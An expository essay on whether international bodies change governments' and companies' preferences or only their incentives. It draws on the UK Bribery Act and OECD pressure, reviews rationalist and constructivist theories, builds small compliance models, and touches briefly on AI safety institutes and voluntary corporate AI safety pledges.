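# Whether international bodies shape actors' preferences or only their incentives

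## What it means to change preferences rather than incentives

International bodies such as the United Nations, the European Union and the World Bank often try to get governments to do things they would not otherwise do. Sometimes they succeed, and scholars of international relations have argued for decades about how. According to Checkel's *Why Comply?* (2001), rationalists usually point to coercion, cost-benefit calculation and material incentives, while constructivists point to social learning, socialisation and norms. The underlying question is whether dealing with an international body can change what an actor wants, or only what it knows and what it stands to gain or lose.

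### A law that an international body asked for

In 1998 the United Kingdom ratified the Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a treaty against bribing foreign officials in international business. The Working Group on Bribery, which includes every party to the treaty, reviews how each country carries it out. The group urged the UK to pass new legislation in 2003, 2005 and 2007. The OECD (2008) announced that, by October 2008, the UK had still not successfully prosecuted any company for such bribery. The group said it was "disappointed and seriously concerned", asked for quarterly written progress reports, and warned that commercial partners and development banks might start running extra checks on British firms.

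Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010. When the next government delayed it, the group's chair, Mark Pieth, rebuked the UK in a public OECD statement (2011). The Act came into force on 1 July 2011.

The UK may have done this because ministers had come to see reducing bribery by British firms as a goal in itself. Parts of the official account fit this explanation. The Ministry of Justice's *Bribery Act 2010* (2018), a memorandum to Parliament, describes bribery as a crime that corrupts a society's ethical values and keeps poor countries poor.

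Or perhaps ministers learned that the old law was weaker than they had thought. It made a company guilty of bribery only if prosecutors could attribute the offence to a person who was its "directing mind or will" (the identification doctrine), and a sales agent abroad is seldom that person. The working group had challenged this rule for years. A government that had always wanted bribing firms punished, and had believed its law could do it, would change the law on learning that it could not. Section 7 of the Act fits this explanation well. It makes a company guilty if someone associated with it pays a bribe for its business, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

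The remaining explanation is that the working group made inaction more damaging for the UK. Public criticism embarrassed ministers, and extra checks would have lost British firms contracts. *The UK Bribery Act 2010 and Accompanying Guidance* (Rose, 2012) says the group's response grew more threatening as the delay went on. Shortly before the Act took effect, the UK government's *UK clamps down on corruption with new Bribery Act* presented it as a boost to the country's reputation as a leader against corruption.

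What the ministers said does not settle the matter, because they gave all of these reasons at once. In his foreword to *The Bribery Act 2010*, the Ministry of Justice's March 2011 guidance for companies, Justice Secretary Kenneth Clarke called bribery a scourge and the existing law out of date, told foreign partners that Britain wanted a leading role, and told firms that the Act was good for business.

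Timing offers a little evidence about whether the working group changed ministers' preferences. In Transparency International's *OECD report deplores UK anti-bribery record* (2008), the head of the campaign group's British branch recalled that the minister Jack Straw had promised a new bribery law eight years before. If Straw meant it, he wanted the law before the working group began to press for it, so the group cannot have given him that preference. If he did not mean it, then ministers' statements are poor evidence of what they want. Timing also weakens the learning explanation, since the group had recommended a new regime of corporate liability in 2005, well before the Act. The warnings of 2008 came much closer to the Act, but so did a workable draft from the Law Commission, the official body that proposes law reforms. An earlier draft bill had failed in 2003, partly because nobody could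 agree how to define bribery, and the Commission delivered its draft only in November 2008.

### Preferences, beliefs and incentives

A preference is a ranking of outcomes, such as a world in which British firms do not bribe, regardless of what the actor must do to reach them. In *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik distinguishes preferences in this sense from strategies, tactics and policies, which other writers also call "preferences". A policy preference is a ranking of courses of action, such as passing the Bribery Act. It depends on the actor's preferences, on its beliefs (what it takes to be true, including what each course of action would lead to) and on its incentives, which are the material or social rewards and penalties that others attach to an action.

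An imaginary minister ranks three outcomes. Her first choice is that firms that bribe face trial and honest firms face no new paperwork. Her second is that firms that bribe face trial and everyone has some paperwork. The outcome she likes least is that firms that bribe go free. As long as she believes the old law works, she keeps it, because it gives her the first outcome. Then a reviewer shows her that the old law cannot convict a large company. She now expects the old law to produce the worst outcome, so she drafts a new one. The reviewer has reversed her policy preference without changing how she ranks the three outcomes.

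Her colleague at the trade ministry cares about exports and has always known that the old law is ineffective, so the reviewer's news does not sway him. He backs the new law too, but because of the warning that development banks may scrutinize British bidders more closely, which means the old law has begun to hurt exports. His ranking of outcomes has not changed. For his preferences to have changed, he would have to come to think a contract won by bribery worse than a contract lost, without a threat or news about consequences to explain the shift.

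Real cases are harder to classify. Shame can be an incentive, even though it looks like an appeal to conscience, because it can work through an actor's existing wish to be well thought of. Chelotti, Dasandi and Jankin (2022), in *Do intergovernmental organizations have a socialization effect on member state preferences?*, accordingly exclude social pressure from socialisation, along with coercion and material reward, because all three can change behaviour without changing preferences. But their definition of socialisation covers acquiring new beliefs as well as new interests, so an organisation that only taught governments facts could meet it.

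Another difficulty is that most ends are means to something else. Governments say they have an interest in maintaining the balance of power, but Moravcsik counts this as an intermediate aim and therefore not a preference. By the same logic, a minister who opposes bribery only because it distorts markets has a preference about markets and a belief about bribery. How much "preference change" researchers find depends on which aims they treat as final, so two researchers can reach different conclusions even if they agree on the facts.

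### What an international body is and what it can do

An international body is an organisation or standing forum through which governments act together. More broadly, the term also covers summits where governments collect pledges from companies.

Few international bodies can compel anyone. The OECD working group has no binding enforcement procedures, as Rose points out, but it can monitor countries through reviews, visits and the kind of quarterly reports it demanded of the UK. It can also inform them. This worked rather well in the UK, where Rose finds that the guidance for companies draws heavily on the OECD's own non-binding advice. Other bodies have stronger rewards and punishments. Membership of an organisation can bring security, trade and legitimacy, and Chelotti and colleagues note that this reward has most force before a country joins. The World Bank can punish firms directly by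 barring them from the projects it finances. Another tool is certification. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has published lists of countries that do not cooperate, and such a list can put off banks and investors without any further order. Finally, bodies can train officials, both in seminars and through regular meetings where the same people see each other year after year.

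A single act often does several of these things. A harsh country review gives ministers information about their law and also humiliates them in front of their peers, which is a large part of why the explanations of the Bribery Act are hard to separate.

Governments' joint work on AI fits the description in part. Governments issued a statement of intent on AI safety science at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That November, government institutes from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to build on it. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called its members technical organisations. The members dropped "safety" from the name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, renaming the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the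 UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The network is a standing forum that works by informing. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the network's first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out what a model can do. This is very different from the OECD group's country reviews. Constructivists expect officials to take on each other's aims in regular meetings of specialists like these, but at least one member describes its role in the older language of bargaining. According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency, the American institute will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The summits are looser still, and influence companies mainly through the publicity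 that surrounds a pledge.

### What it means for a state or a company to want something

A minister can want something in the ordinary sense, but it is less obvious what it means for "the UK" to want it. The government that passed the Bribery Act left office within weeks, and the coalition that replaced it postponed the Act before bringing it into force. People within the state also had different jobs. In 2008 the working group demanded that the Attorney General, a member of the government, lose the power to instruct the Serious Fraud Office about individual foreign bribery cases.

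Moravcsik treats the state as "not an actor but a representative institution", which rival coalitions capture and recapture. On this view, a state's preferences are those of whichever part of society its government represents, and courts, regulators and ministries may each pursue different preferences. A state's preferences can therefore change when different people come to power, even if no one changes their mind.

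International bodies can bring about something similar. Duck of Minerva (2013), a blog on international politics, summarises the argument using trade as an example. Before a country joins an institution, firms that compete with imports have already organised, but exporters have not. Joining gives exporters a reason to organise, which shifts the balance of pressure on the government and moves policy towards compliance. Every firm still wants what it wanted before, and only its incentives have changed. On Moravcsik's definition, however, the state's preferences have arguably changed. A claim that an institution "changed preferences" is therefore unclear unless it specifies whose preferences changed.

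It is also hard to say what a company wants, and criminal law has had to take a position on this. Under the identification doctrine, a company's intention is that of somebody senior. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act, liability depends instead on what procedures the company had. Anyone asking what a company wants can similarly look at its leaders' convictions or at its budgets, rules and promotions. The convictions are the more natural place to look, but they are lost when the leaders leave. Budgets, rules and promotions last longer, though a firm can adopt a rule for show.

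Research on socialisation mostly starts with individuals. Chelotti and colleagues name two groups, the national civil servants who meet regularly in an organisation and the senior politicians who represent their countries there. A politician whose views change may be able to decide the matter alone. A civil servant has to work indirectly, by drafting advice that shapes the options a superior sees or by rising to a more powerful post. Either can also write the new view into law, guidance or training, so that successors who never attended a meeting inherit it. All of these routes can fail. Even though Straw was Home Secretary when he made his promise, the law took about ten years.

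### Why the answer matters

If an international body has changed only incentives, compliance should end when the incentives do. The body must therefore keep inspecting and rewarding for as long as it wants compliance.

The psychologist Herbert Kelman found this pattern in individuals. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) describes a 1958 experiment in which Black first-year college students heard one of four taped interviews about the Supreme Court's ruling on school segregation. One speaker came across as having power over rewards, one as attractive, one as credible, and one as none of these. The students answered one questionnaire while the speaker observed them, one with the speaker only in mind, and one with neither. The powerful speaker's influence appeared only under observation. The attractive speaker's influence lasted while the students had the speaker in mind, and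 the credible speaker's influence did not depend on being observed or on having the speaker in mind. In an earlier study by Kelman, schoolchildren who were offered a reward and put under strong pressure to endorse a view conformed the most, but those with a freer choice changed their attitudes more.

The experiment studied students rather than governments, and it supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. Kelman calls the durable kind of influence internalisation, which he defines as accepting an idea because it fits values one already holds. Much of that is learning, in the sense of the first minister above. If actors keep complying after the rewards end, this is evidence against an explanation based only on incentives. It does not show that their preferences changed, because the effects of learning a fact can also last.

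The later history of the Bribery Act is only suggestive on this point. In 2019 a House of Lords committee judged the law exemplary, according to UK Parliament's *Bribery Act 2010 "an exemplary piece of legislation", say Lords Committee* (2019). In March 2025 the Serious Fraud Office joined French and Swiss prosecutors in a new anti-corruption taskforce, just over a month after President Trump ordered a pause in enforcement of the American law on foreign bribery. The office's director denied any connection, according to a law firm's note to clients, Skadden's *UK, France and Switzerland Focus on Enforcement With New Anti-Corruption Taskforce* (2025). British prosecutors, at least, were not easing off when the Americans did. But the UK was still a party to the OECD convention and so still faced outside pressure, and one agency's keenness is weak evidence of a whole government's preferences.

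Companies that build advanced AI now present the same problem. At the Seoul summit in 2024, a group of them promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. The promise was voluntary, and no authority could penalise them for breaking it. Some firms may keep it because their leaders rank a safe release above an early one, others because they have learned something about the risks, and others because customers, employees and legislators are watching. Where this scrutiny is the main reason, commitments should weaken once attention moves elsewhere or rivals abandon theirs. A company whose leaders prefer a safe release to an early one should be willing to lose some ground to competitors before it gives up the promise.

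## The rationalist and constructivist accounts

In the rationalist account, governments come to an international body with their preferences already fixed. Scholars who expect a promise to weaken once nobody is watching usually hold some form of this view. In the constructivist account, dealings within and with the body can change those preferences, and can also change an actor's identity, meaning its idea of what kind of state or company it is.

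### Institutions for governments that know what they want

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane gave the standard explanation of why self-interested governments set up international institutions. He compared world politics to a market in which useful deals often fail to happen. Two governments may both stand to gain from an agreement and still not reach one, because working out terms is slow and neither can be sure that the other will keep its word. Economists call the effort of making and policing a deal its transaction costs. An institution lowers them by giving governments a standing place to negotiate, common rules and regular information about what the others are doing. Governments that join get more of what they already wanted, and the argument doesn't require their preferences to change.

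In *International Institutions* (1988), an address to his fellow scholars, Keohane called his own approach "rationalistic" and contrasted it with a "reflective" one, whose followers thought that institutions also shape what people want. He conceded that rationalists take preferences as given and so cannot explain where they come from. He complained that the reflective writers had no research programme that could show whether they were right.

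John Mearsheimer thought that even Keohane gave institutions too much credit. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), he argued that they mostly reflect the distribution of power among states and have little effect of their own. Powerful states design institutions to serve their interests and obey them only as long as they do. In his view, the balance of power between the Americans and the Soviets kept the peace in Europe during the Cold War, and the Americans used NATO to manage their side of it. He also argued that a government may refuse a beneficial deal if a possible enemy would gain more. If Mearsheimer is right, an institution whose members consistently obey its rules may have achieved nothing, because they agreed only to what they already intended to do. Social scientists call this false appearance of influence a selection effect.

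Keohane and Mearsheimer disagree about whether institutions matter, but they have much the same idea of what governments are like. In *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, March and Olsen (1998), writing as students of organisations, find the gap between the two schools fairly narrow. In both, governments calculate their own advantage and never honour a contract out of a sense of obligation. Both also mostly leave unexplained where a government's interests come from.

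Moravcsik fills that gap with domestic politics. In his account, domestic groups first shape their government's preferences, and the government then bargains with other governments. The governments set up an institution only after that, to hold one another to the bargain.

Moravcsik's best example is the European Convention on Human Rights, which one might have expected ideals to explain. *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000) examines the negotiations that produced it after the Second World War. Newly established democracies pushed for a court with binding powers, while the old democracies resisted it. If convinced liberal states had been spreading their values, the old democracies should have pushed hardest. Moravcsik argues that the new democracies feared a return to dictatorship at home and wanted to constrain their successors. This is strong evidence about why governments built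 the court, but decades of living with its judgments could still have changed what they wanted.

### How conduct changes while preferences stay fixed

Two exporting countries have promised each other to prosecute their own firms for bribing officials abroad. If both keep the promise, each gets a payoff of 3 a year. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, the country that lets its firms bribe gets 4, and the other gets 0 because its firms lose the contracts. Both governments rank the outcomes by these payoffs, and their rankings stay the same throughout.

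In any single year, a government does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other country does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which liberal scholars of international relations borrowed from economics to show that even self-seeking states can cooperate if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each government values a payoff next year at 80% of the same payoff now, and will stop prosecuting for good once it finds the other cheating. Keeping the promise for ever is worth 15. Cheating is worth 8 if the partner finds out after one year, 13.9 after four years and 15.1 after five. So a government that expects to hide its cheating for five years will cheat.

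More generally, let T be the cheat's yearly payoff, R the payoff when both comply and P the payoff when neither does. Let δ be the present value of a payoff of 1 next year, and n the number of years before discovery. Complying pays as long as

δⁿ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In the example, the right-hand side is one third. An international body that monitors both countries makes n smaller. A review every three years is enough to make both governments prosecute, although neither cares more about bribery than before.

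Through reputation, cheating also affects a country's dealings with governments it did not hurt. If the body publishes its reviews, those governments learn that the country breaks its word, and they offer it worse terms in the next treaty. Linkage means tying one agreement to another. Suppose discovery still takes five years, but the partner would then also withdraw from a tax agreement worth 1 a year to the cheat. The cheat would lose about 1.6 in present value and gain less than 0.1 from cheating.

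Compliance of this kind ends if the reviews stop or if the partner loses interest in retaliating. It may also end if a government starts to care less about the future, for example because it expects to lose the next election.

The argument depends heavily on the threat of retaliation, which is credible for tariffs or weapons. It is much less credible for human rights, since no government will start torturing its own citizens because a neighbour has done so. On human rights, rationalists have to rely on reputation, linkage to aid or trade, or domestic motives of the kind Moravcsik found.

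### Interests that form in interaction

Constructivists ask where the numbers in such an example come from. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), Alexander Wendt imagined two actors meeting for the first time. One makes a gesture, the other guesses what it means and responds, and the first then has to guess what the response means. After enough rounds, each knows what to expect from the other. Each has also learned to see itself partly as the other sees it, and so has a role, such as enemy or friend. In Wendt's account, actors acquire their interests along with these roles.

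Wendt later illustrated the point by observing that five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than five hundred British ones. The example shows well enough that weapons have no fixed meaning, but it is weaker evidence that interests change, because a rationalist can answer that Americans simply believe Britain will not attack them.

Friendship between states is a better candidate for a change in preferences. *Social Theory of International Politics* (Wendt, 1999) describes three cultures of international politics, in which states treat one another as enemies, rivals or friends. Friends count each other's security as part of their own. A government that becomes willing to make sacrifices for another state's safety, with nothing to gain in return, has changed how it ranks outcomes. Wendt names interdependence, common fate, growing similarity and self-restraint as the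 forces that can move states from one culture to another. Friendship depends on self-restraint because no state will identify with a neighbour that it expects to absorb it.

In Wendt's account, states may follow a rule because others force them to, because doing so serves their interests, or because they think the rule is legitimate. Only in the last case has the culture changed what they want, and an outside observer may find it hard to tell which case applies.

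March and Olsen distinguish two ways people make decisions. Under the logic of consequences, an actor compares the likely results of its options with its preferences. Under the logic of appropriateness, it works out what kind of situation it is in, what kind of actor it is, and what the rules require of such an actor in that situation. A justice minister deciding whether to prosecute a bribery case would weigh the likely consequences under the first logic, but under the second she would ask what a party to the anti-bribery convention is supposed to do with such a case. An international body can influence her under the first logic only by changing those consequences, whereas under the second it can offer her a different view of the situation or of her own role.

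Following the logic of appropriateness is different from changing one's preferences. A minister may follow the convention's rules out of duty while still privately caring more about winning export contracts than about keeping them clean. Another may have come to hate bribery but decide how to fight it by calculating consequences. Constructivists therefore make two claims, one about where preferences come from and one about how much people rely on them when deciding, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

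March and Olsen think most actions mix the two logics, and they describe several ways the two might fit together. People may follow whichever logic is clearer, so that they fall back on rules when they cannot tell what the consequences will be. They may also use one logic to settle the main lines of a decision and the other to settle the details.

They also suggest that the balance shifts with time. Actors enter a relationship for what they can get from it, then develop rules and identities through experience and pass these on to their successors. If so, long-standing members should respond less to changes in payoffs than new ones do. A rationalist would expect something similar, because following a routine saves the effort of making a new decision each time. The two explanations' predictions should differ when the stakes rise sharply, because actors who follow a routine only for convenience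 then have a reason to reconsider it.

### The life cycle of a norm

Wendt's theory covers the whole system of states but explains little about how a particular standard spreads. Martha Finnemore, who had earlier studied how UNESCO taught governments to want science policies, took up this question with Kathryn Sikkink in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They divide the life of a norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour for actors of a given kind, into three stages and expect different motives in each.

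Norms begin with people who campaign for them, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross. Empathy and conviction explain such people better than any gain they could have expected. They work mainly by persuasion. Dunant and his colleagues had to talk commanders out of treating captured medical staff as spoils of war, and according to Finnemore and Sikkink they did it partly by arguing that protecting the wounded was compatible with the commanders' war aims. That argument appealed to the commanders' beliefs, since a general could accept it without changing what he wanted.

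Once enough states have adopted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and then spreads quickly, which Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade. Their main example is women's suffrage. It took from 1848, the year of the Seneca Falls convention on women's rights, until 1930 for twenty states to adopt it, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country had acted without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards some acted without it. The campaign against landmines moved much faster. About sixty states backed a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

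Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely tip before about a third of states have adopted them, and that some states matter more than others. France and Britain both produced landmines, so their support for a ban in mid-1997 counted for more than support from a country that had none. The United States' refusal to join did not stop the cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has explained why norms tip when they do. A threshold drawn from a few successful campaigns is also of little use in predicting the next one.

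Finnemore and Sikkink argue that the cascade is driven mainly by socialisation, the process by which an actor takes on the norms of a group it deals with. Leaders want to belong and to be well regarded. International approval also helps a government at home, because citizens judge it partly by what other countries think of it. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research by Amy Gurowitz, who found Japan more open than Germany to international norms on refugees and attributed this to Japan's insecurity about its standing as a leader.

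In the last stage, internalisation, actors follow the norm for its own sake and may stop noticing that they have a choice. Few people now debate, for example, whether women should vote. Kelman used the same word for a weaker condition, accepting an idea because it fits one's existing values. Finnemore and Sikkink give professional training as one route to this stage, since economists and ecologists learn to value certain things along with their technical skills. During the clean-up of the Mediterranean, ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists, who then changed policy.

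The suffrage figures are hard for Moravcsik's account to explain. If preferences come from domestic groups, a country where no group was demanding the vote for women had little reason to grant it. But the figures do not show that the later adopters had come to believe in women's suffrage. Each new adopter makes the remaining states look more backward, so adoption can accelerate even if no government changes its mind. Finnemore and Sikkink themselves say that conviction matters most at the start and at the end, and that the motives in between are largely social rewards. Researchers are therefore likely to find support for the rationalist account if they study a norm in mid-cascade, but not if they study its campaigners.

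### Mechanisms between bargaining and belief

Johnston (2001), in *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments*, pointed out that socialisation was central to constructivist work, yet few writers had explained how it happens to individual participants. Johnston examined two processes that might explain it, persuasion and social influence. Persuasion changes what someone thinks, without reward or threat. Social influence uses praise, shame or status to produce what Johnston calls "public conformity without private acceptance" (quoted in Chelotti et al.).

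The distinction between persuasion and social influence affects how an international body should be designed. Persuasion should work best in small groups that decide by consensus and let officials discuss issues freely. Social influence depends on an audience, so it should be stronger when a body has more members and records its votes. This effect of size runs against a familiar argument in economics that small groups cooperate more easily because each member can see what the others contribute.

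Johnston's *Social States*, a study of China in international security institutions, adds mimicking. A newcomer to a forum copies what the others do because that is the safest way to get by. It has not yet worked out whether the behaviour serves its interests, let alone whether it approves. Copying can still have lasting effects if the newcomer sets up an office or trains specialists to do it.

Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, uses a different classification, with three mechanisms. Strategic calculation covers responses to material or social rewards and penalties, so it includes most of Johnston's social influence. In role playing, an official behaves as the committee expects because that is appropriate in the setting, without weighing the consequences. In normative suasion, argument convinces the official that the norm is right. Checkel counts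 role playing and normative suasion as socialisation, although only normative suasion requires the official to hold new values.

In *Socializing States*, the lawyers Goodman and Jinks discuss human rights law, where material rewards are often weak and real persuasion is rare. Alongside material inducement and persuasion, they propose acculturation, in which a state adopts the practices of a group it belongs to or hopes to join. Acculturation includes copying and the pursuit of status, and depends more on the state's relation to the group than on the merits of the rule. For example, a government may set up a human rights commission because modern states have them. This should often lead to decoupling, where governments adopt the rule on paper but don't change what they do.

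Acculturation resembles what Kelman called identification, in which people accept influence to keep up a relationship that is part of their self-image. In an experiment he published in 1960, people heard a taped talk in favour of a new science education programme. One version linked the programme with groups that listeners admired, and another explained how it would serve the value of personal responsibility. Listeners to the second version held attitudes that depended less on having the speaker in mind and extended more readily to other issues. Two kinds of influence that both produce apparent agreement can therefore have different later effects, at least in individuals. Kelman also specified the conditions under which each kind of influence ends, and much of the last column below applies his reasoning to states.

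| Mechanism | Do preferences change? | What would end the compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Material reward or penalty | No | The reward or penalty stops, or cheating becomes easy to hide |
| Social influence (Johnston) | No | The audience stops watching, or its opinion stops mattering |
| Mimicking (Johnston) | No | The newcomer learns enough to judge for itself, or the others change what they do |
| Role playing (Checkel) | Not necessarily | The official leaves the committee, or another role becomes more pressing |
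| Acculturation (Goodman and Jinks) | Only in part | The group drops the practice, or the state stops identifying with the group |
| Persuasion about facts | No, only beliefs | New evidence |
| Persuasion about ends (Checkel's normative suasion) | Yes | A further change of values, or the replacement of those persuaded |

Persuasion takes up two rows because the word covers changing beliefs as well as changing preferences, and real arguments usually attempt both at once.

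One mechanism can also lead to another. An official may begin by copying, settle into a role, and come to believe in it. Finnemore and Sikkink mention cognitive dissonance as one possible reason. People dislike acting against their beliefs, and some relieve the discomfort by changing the beliefs. They warn that it is hard to generalise from individuals to states, and an official's discomfort is likely to be slight if everyone in her capital knows she is only pretending.

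### Whether the two accounts compete

In 2002 the rationalist scholar James Fearon and Wendt wrote a handbook chapter called *Rationalism v. Constructivism*. They proposed treating the two approaches as analytical tools, so that scholars need not choose one as the true description of the world. According to Taylor's (2010) online summary of the chapter, the debate is about how to study international relations, not about international relations itself. Someone modelling a week of treaty negotiations can reasonably assume that each side's aims are fixed, but that assumption would rule out the answer in advance for someone asking how German officials came to think of themselves as Europeans.

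This resolves much of the disagreement, since a scholar who assumes fixed preferences for one purpose is not claiming that preferences never change. But whether a minister ranks outcomes differently after ten years of meetings is a factual question, which no choice of method can decide. Chelotti and colleagues recall that Wendt himself called the issue empirical in 1992.

Both sides can define their terms so broadly that there is no longer a question to settle. March and Olsen observe that people committed to the logic of consequences see rules as devices for saving effort, while people committed to the logic of appropriateness see calculation as the rule for certain roles, such as that of an investor. No evidence could count against a rationalist who may add a taste for obedience whenever a state obeys, or against a constructivist who can always find a suitable rule.

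A more useful rationalist reply to the evidence on socialisation is that status and shame are incentives too. Finnemore and Sikkink accept the technical point, since rational choice theory does not require actors to care only about money and power. They cite the economist B. Douglas Bernheim, who derived customs, fads and subcultures from the assumption that people care about status and other people's opinions. In his model, people with quite different tastes may all conform because they lose esteem for even small departures. Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, goes further and treats socialisation itself as reinforcement, whose success depends on long-term costs and benefits.

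Constructivists answer that shame works only on someone who cares about the opinion of those doing the shaming. A government may be embarrassed by criticism from its allies but boast of criticism from its enemies. Its identity determines which group it counts as its own, and constructivists think international bodies can change that identity.

A simple formula makes the disagreement between the two sides clearer. Let an action's value to a government be m + w × a, where m is how good or bad the government finds the results apart from anyone's opinion, a is the approval the group offers, and w is how much the government cares about that approval. Suppose that passing a law has m = −2 and a = 3, and that w is 0.5. The total is −0.5, so the government does nothing. If the group doubles its approval, the total rises to 1 and the law passes. This is social influence, with preferences unchanged.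 Years of meetings could instead raise w from 0.5 to 1 while a stays at 3. The total is again 1 and the law passes, but this time because the government has come to care more about the group's approval.

Rationalists can also try to explain w. If foreign approval helps a government stay in power, as Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, then caring about it is just another means to an end the government already had. In that case, w should rise and fall with the government's need for support at home. If w instead rises with years of contact, regardless of the domestic situation, the constructivist explanation is better.

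Even then, a change of preferences may not have the result people usually hope for. If the group stops offering praise, a is 0 and the total falls to −2 whatever the value of w. A government that has come to care about the group will still abandon the law when the group loses interest in the law. Only a change in m, the value the government places on the results themselves, would keep the law in place without outside attention.

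## What evidence could tell the accounts apart

The value a government places on a law's results depends on what it believes and what it wants. A slightly more detailed formula separates the two and shows why they can look the same to an outside observer.

### A small model of compliance

Suppose an international body asks coastal governments to inspect oil tankers, and that inspections prevent every spill. Let p be the chance of a spill without inspections, as the government believes it to be, and L how much the government minds a spill. Others offer an outside reward r for inspecting, which may be money, praise or the absence of a penalty. The inspections cost c. The government complies if

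pL + r > c.

Here L is a preference, p is a belief and r is an incentive.

Suppose c is 5. Government A has pL = 1 and r = 6, while government B has pL = 6 and r = 1. Both have a total of 7, so both inspect, and their inspections alone do not distinguish them. Rising costs would not distinguish them either, because both stop when c reaches 7. But if the reward disappears, A's total falls to 1 and it stops inspecting, while B's falls to 6 and it continues.

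B's higher value may come entirely from a belief, so it doesn't show that B has better preferences. Suppose A has L = 10 and thinks the chance of a spill is 0.1. The body's engineers then convince it that the chance is 0.6. Its pL rises from 1 to 6, the same as B's, and it will now inspect without a reward, although it minds a spill as much as before. If A still put the chance at 0.1, it would need L = 60 to reach the same value, which would mean minding a spill six times as much, a change of preference.

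New evidence could separate learning from a change of preferences. If a later study convinces everyone that the chance of a spill is 0.1, the government that had trusted the engineers sees its expected loss fall back to 1 and stops inspecting. The government with L = 60, which now cares more about spills, keeps inspecting. It should also start to worry about pipelines and offshore wells, which the engineers never mentioned. But researchers seldom find a case where a body's advice turns out to be wrong, so they often cannot tell which of the two has happened.

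Even the contrast between A and B does not always hold. Without the reward, A loses 4 by continuing to inspect, but it will continue if it would lose more than 4 by stopping. Stopping may require it to repeal a law, dismiss its inspectors and explain itself to voters who live near the coast. B will stop if c rises to 8, perhaps because shipowners have begun to use foreign ports, even though it minds spills as much as before. So neither persistence nor a broken promise proves whether an actor has internalised a norm.

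A broken promise is more informative if the cost of compliance, c, has hardly changed. B would comply as long as c stayed below 7, so a government that stops complying when c rises from 5 to 5.5 never had B's reasons to comply.

### Where the two governments would behave differently

Researchers cannot observe pL or r directly, so they look for situations in which A and B would act differently. Later studies mostly rely on five of these situations.

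The timing of a government's improvement can help tell the accounts apart. If membership of an organisation is the reward, a government will improve shortly before it joins and little afterwards. Persuasion usually takes many meetings, so a government whose preferences are changing should improve gradually over years of membership. *Instrumental or intrinsic?* (Weyrauch and Steinert, 2021) uses timing in this way to study human rights records. A sudden improvement just before entry is fairly good evidence that the government was responding to an incentive. Gradual improvement is harder to interpret, because governments also learn gradually, and pressure from other members may take years to build up.

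Removing the reward comes closest to the model. This happens when an aid programme ends, a state leaves an organisation, or a candidate joins the European Union, which can then no longer refuse it entry. If compliance collapses even though complying is no harder than before, the reward was sustaining it. If compliance survives, preferences may have changed, but the cause may also be learning, the difficulty of reversal or some other reward. Rewards also do not end at random. A donor may stop paying in countries where it thinks the new practice is already secure, which makes persistence look more common than it is.

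Private conduct can distinguish A from B because most outside rewards depend on somebody watching. If q is the chance that others will notice whether a government inspects, A's total is 1 + 6q, so A stops inspecting once q falls to two thirds, whereas B inspects even if nobody will know. Kelman could make his students believe that the speaker would or would not see their answers, but scholars who study governments have to wait for archives to open or use anonymous surveys. If officials act the same way in private as in public, the wish to be seen complying is unlikely to be their motive, provided they thought they were unobserved. But many officials write their minutes knowing that a journalist or a successor may read them.

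Another sign is substitution towards hidden violations. International bodies can reward only what they can measure. If the body counts inspections of large tankers, A can let shipowners move their oil to small barges that nobody counts, and keep the reward while avoiding much of the burden of complying. A government that minds spills has no reason to allow this. Similarly, a government under pressure to release political prisoners may make its opponents disappear instead, because outsiders find it harder to prove who took them. Substitution strongly suggests that a government cares about the measure and not the harm, unless the shipowners switched to barges without its knowledge. The absence of substitution shows less, since the government may have had no easy way to hide a violation.

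Finally, researchers can look at behaviour where little is at stake, such as the speeches at the UN's annual General Debate that Chelotti and colleagues study. These speeches might reflect what a government really thinks, but we can learn more from them about the direction of a preference than about its strength. If complying costs only 0.5, A will do it without any reward, since its pL is 1, but it would still refuse if complying cost 5. A small reward can also be enough to change such behaviour. A government that does not mind spills at all will denounce them in a speech if the applause is worth 0.6 to it.

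These tests fail for different reasons, so a study that combines them is more convincing. For example, inspections might outlast the reward because the government is reluctant to dismiss its inspectors, but that reluctance could not explain why the government also starts to check the barges that nobody counts.

### Promises that ask for little

All five tests are about why an actor complies, and none shows that an international body is responsible. A government may behave like B in every test because it objected to oil spills long before the body existed. If such governments are the ones that join, their compliance is a selection effect. That is a problem for both accounts, because the body may have changed neither governments' preferences nor their incentives.

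Governments choose what to promise as well as whether to promise anything. By the 1990s, several scholars of international law and politics had found that states mostly keep their treaties and that enforcement has little to do with it. This "managerial school" blamed most violations on vague wording, governments' limited capacity, or social and economic changes outside their control. It recommended technical help, openness and better ways to settle disputes instead of punishment.

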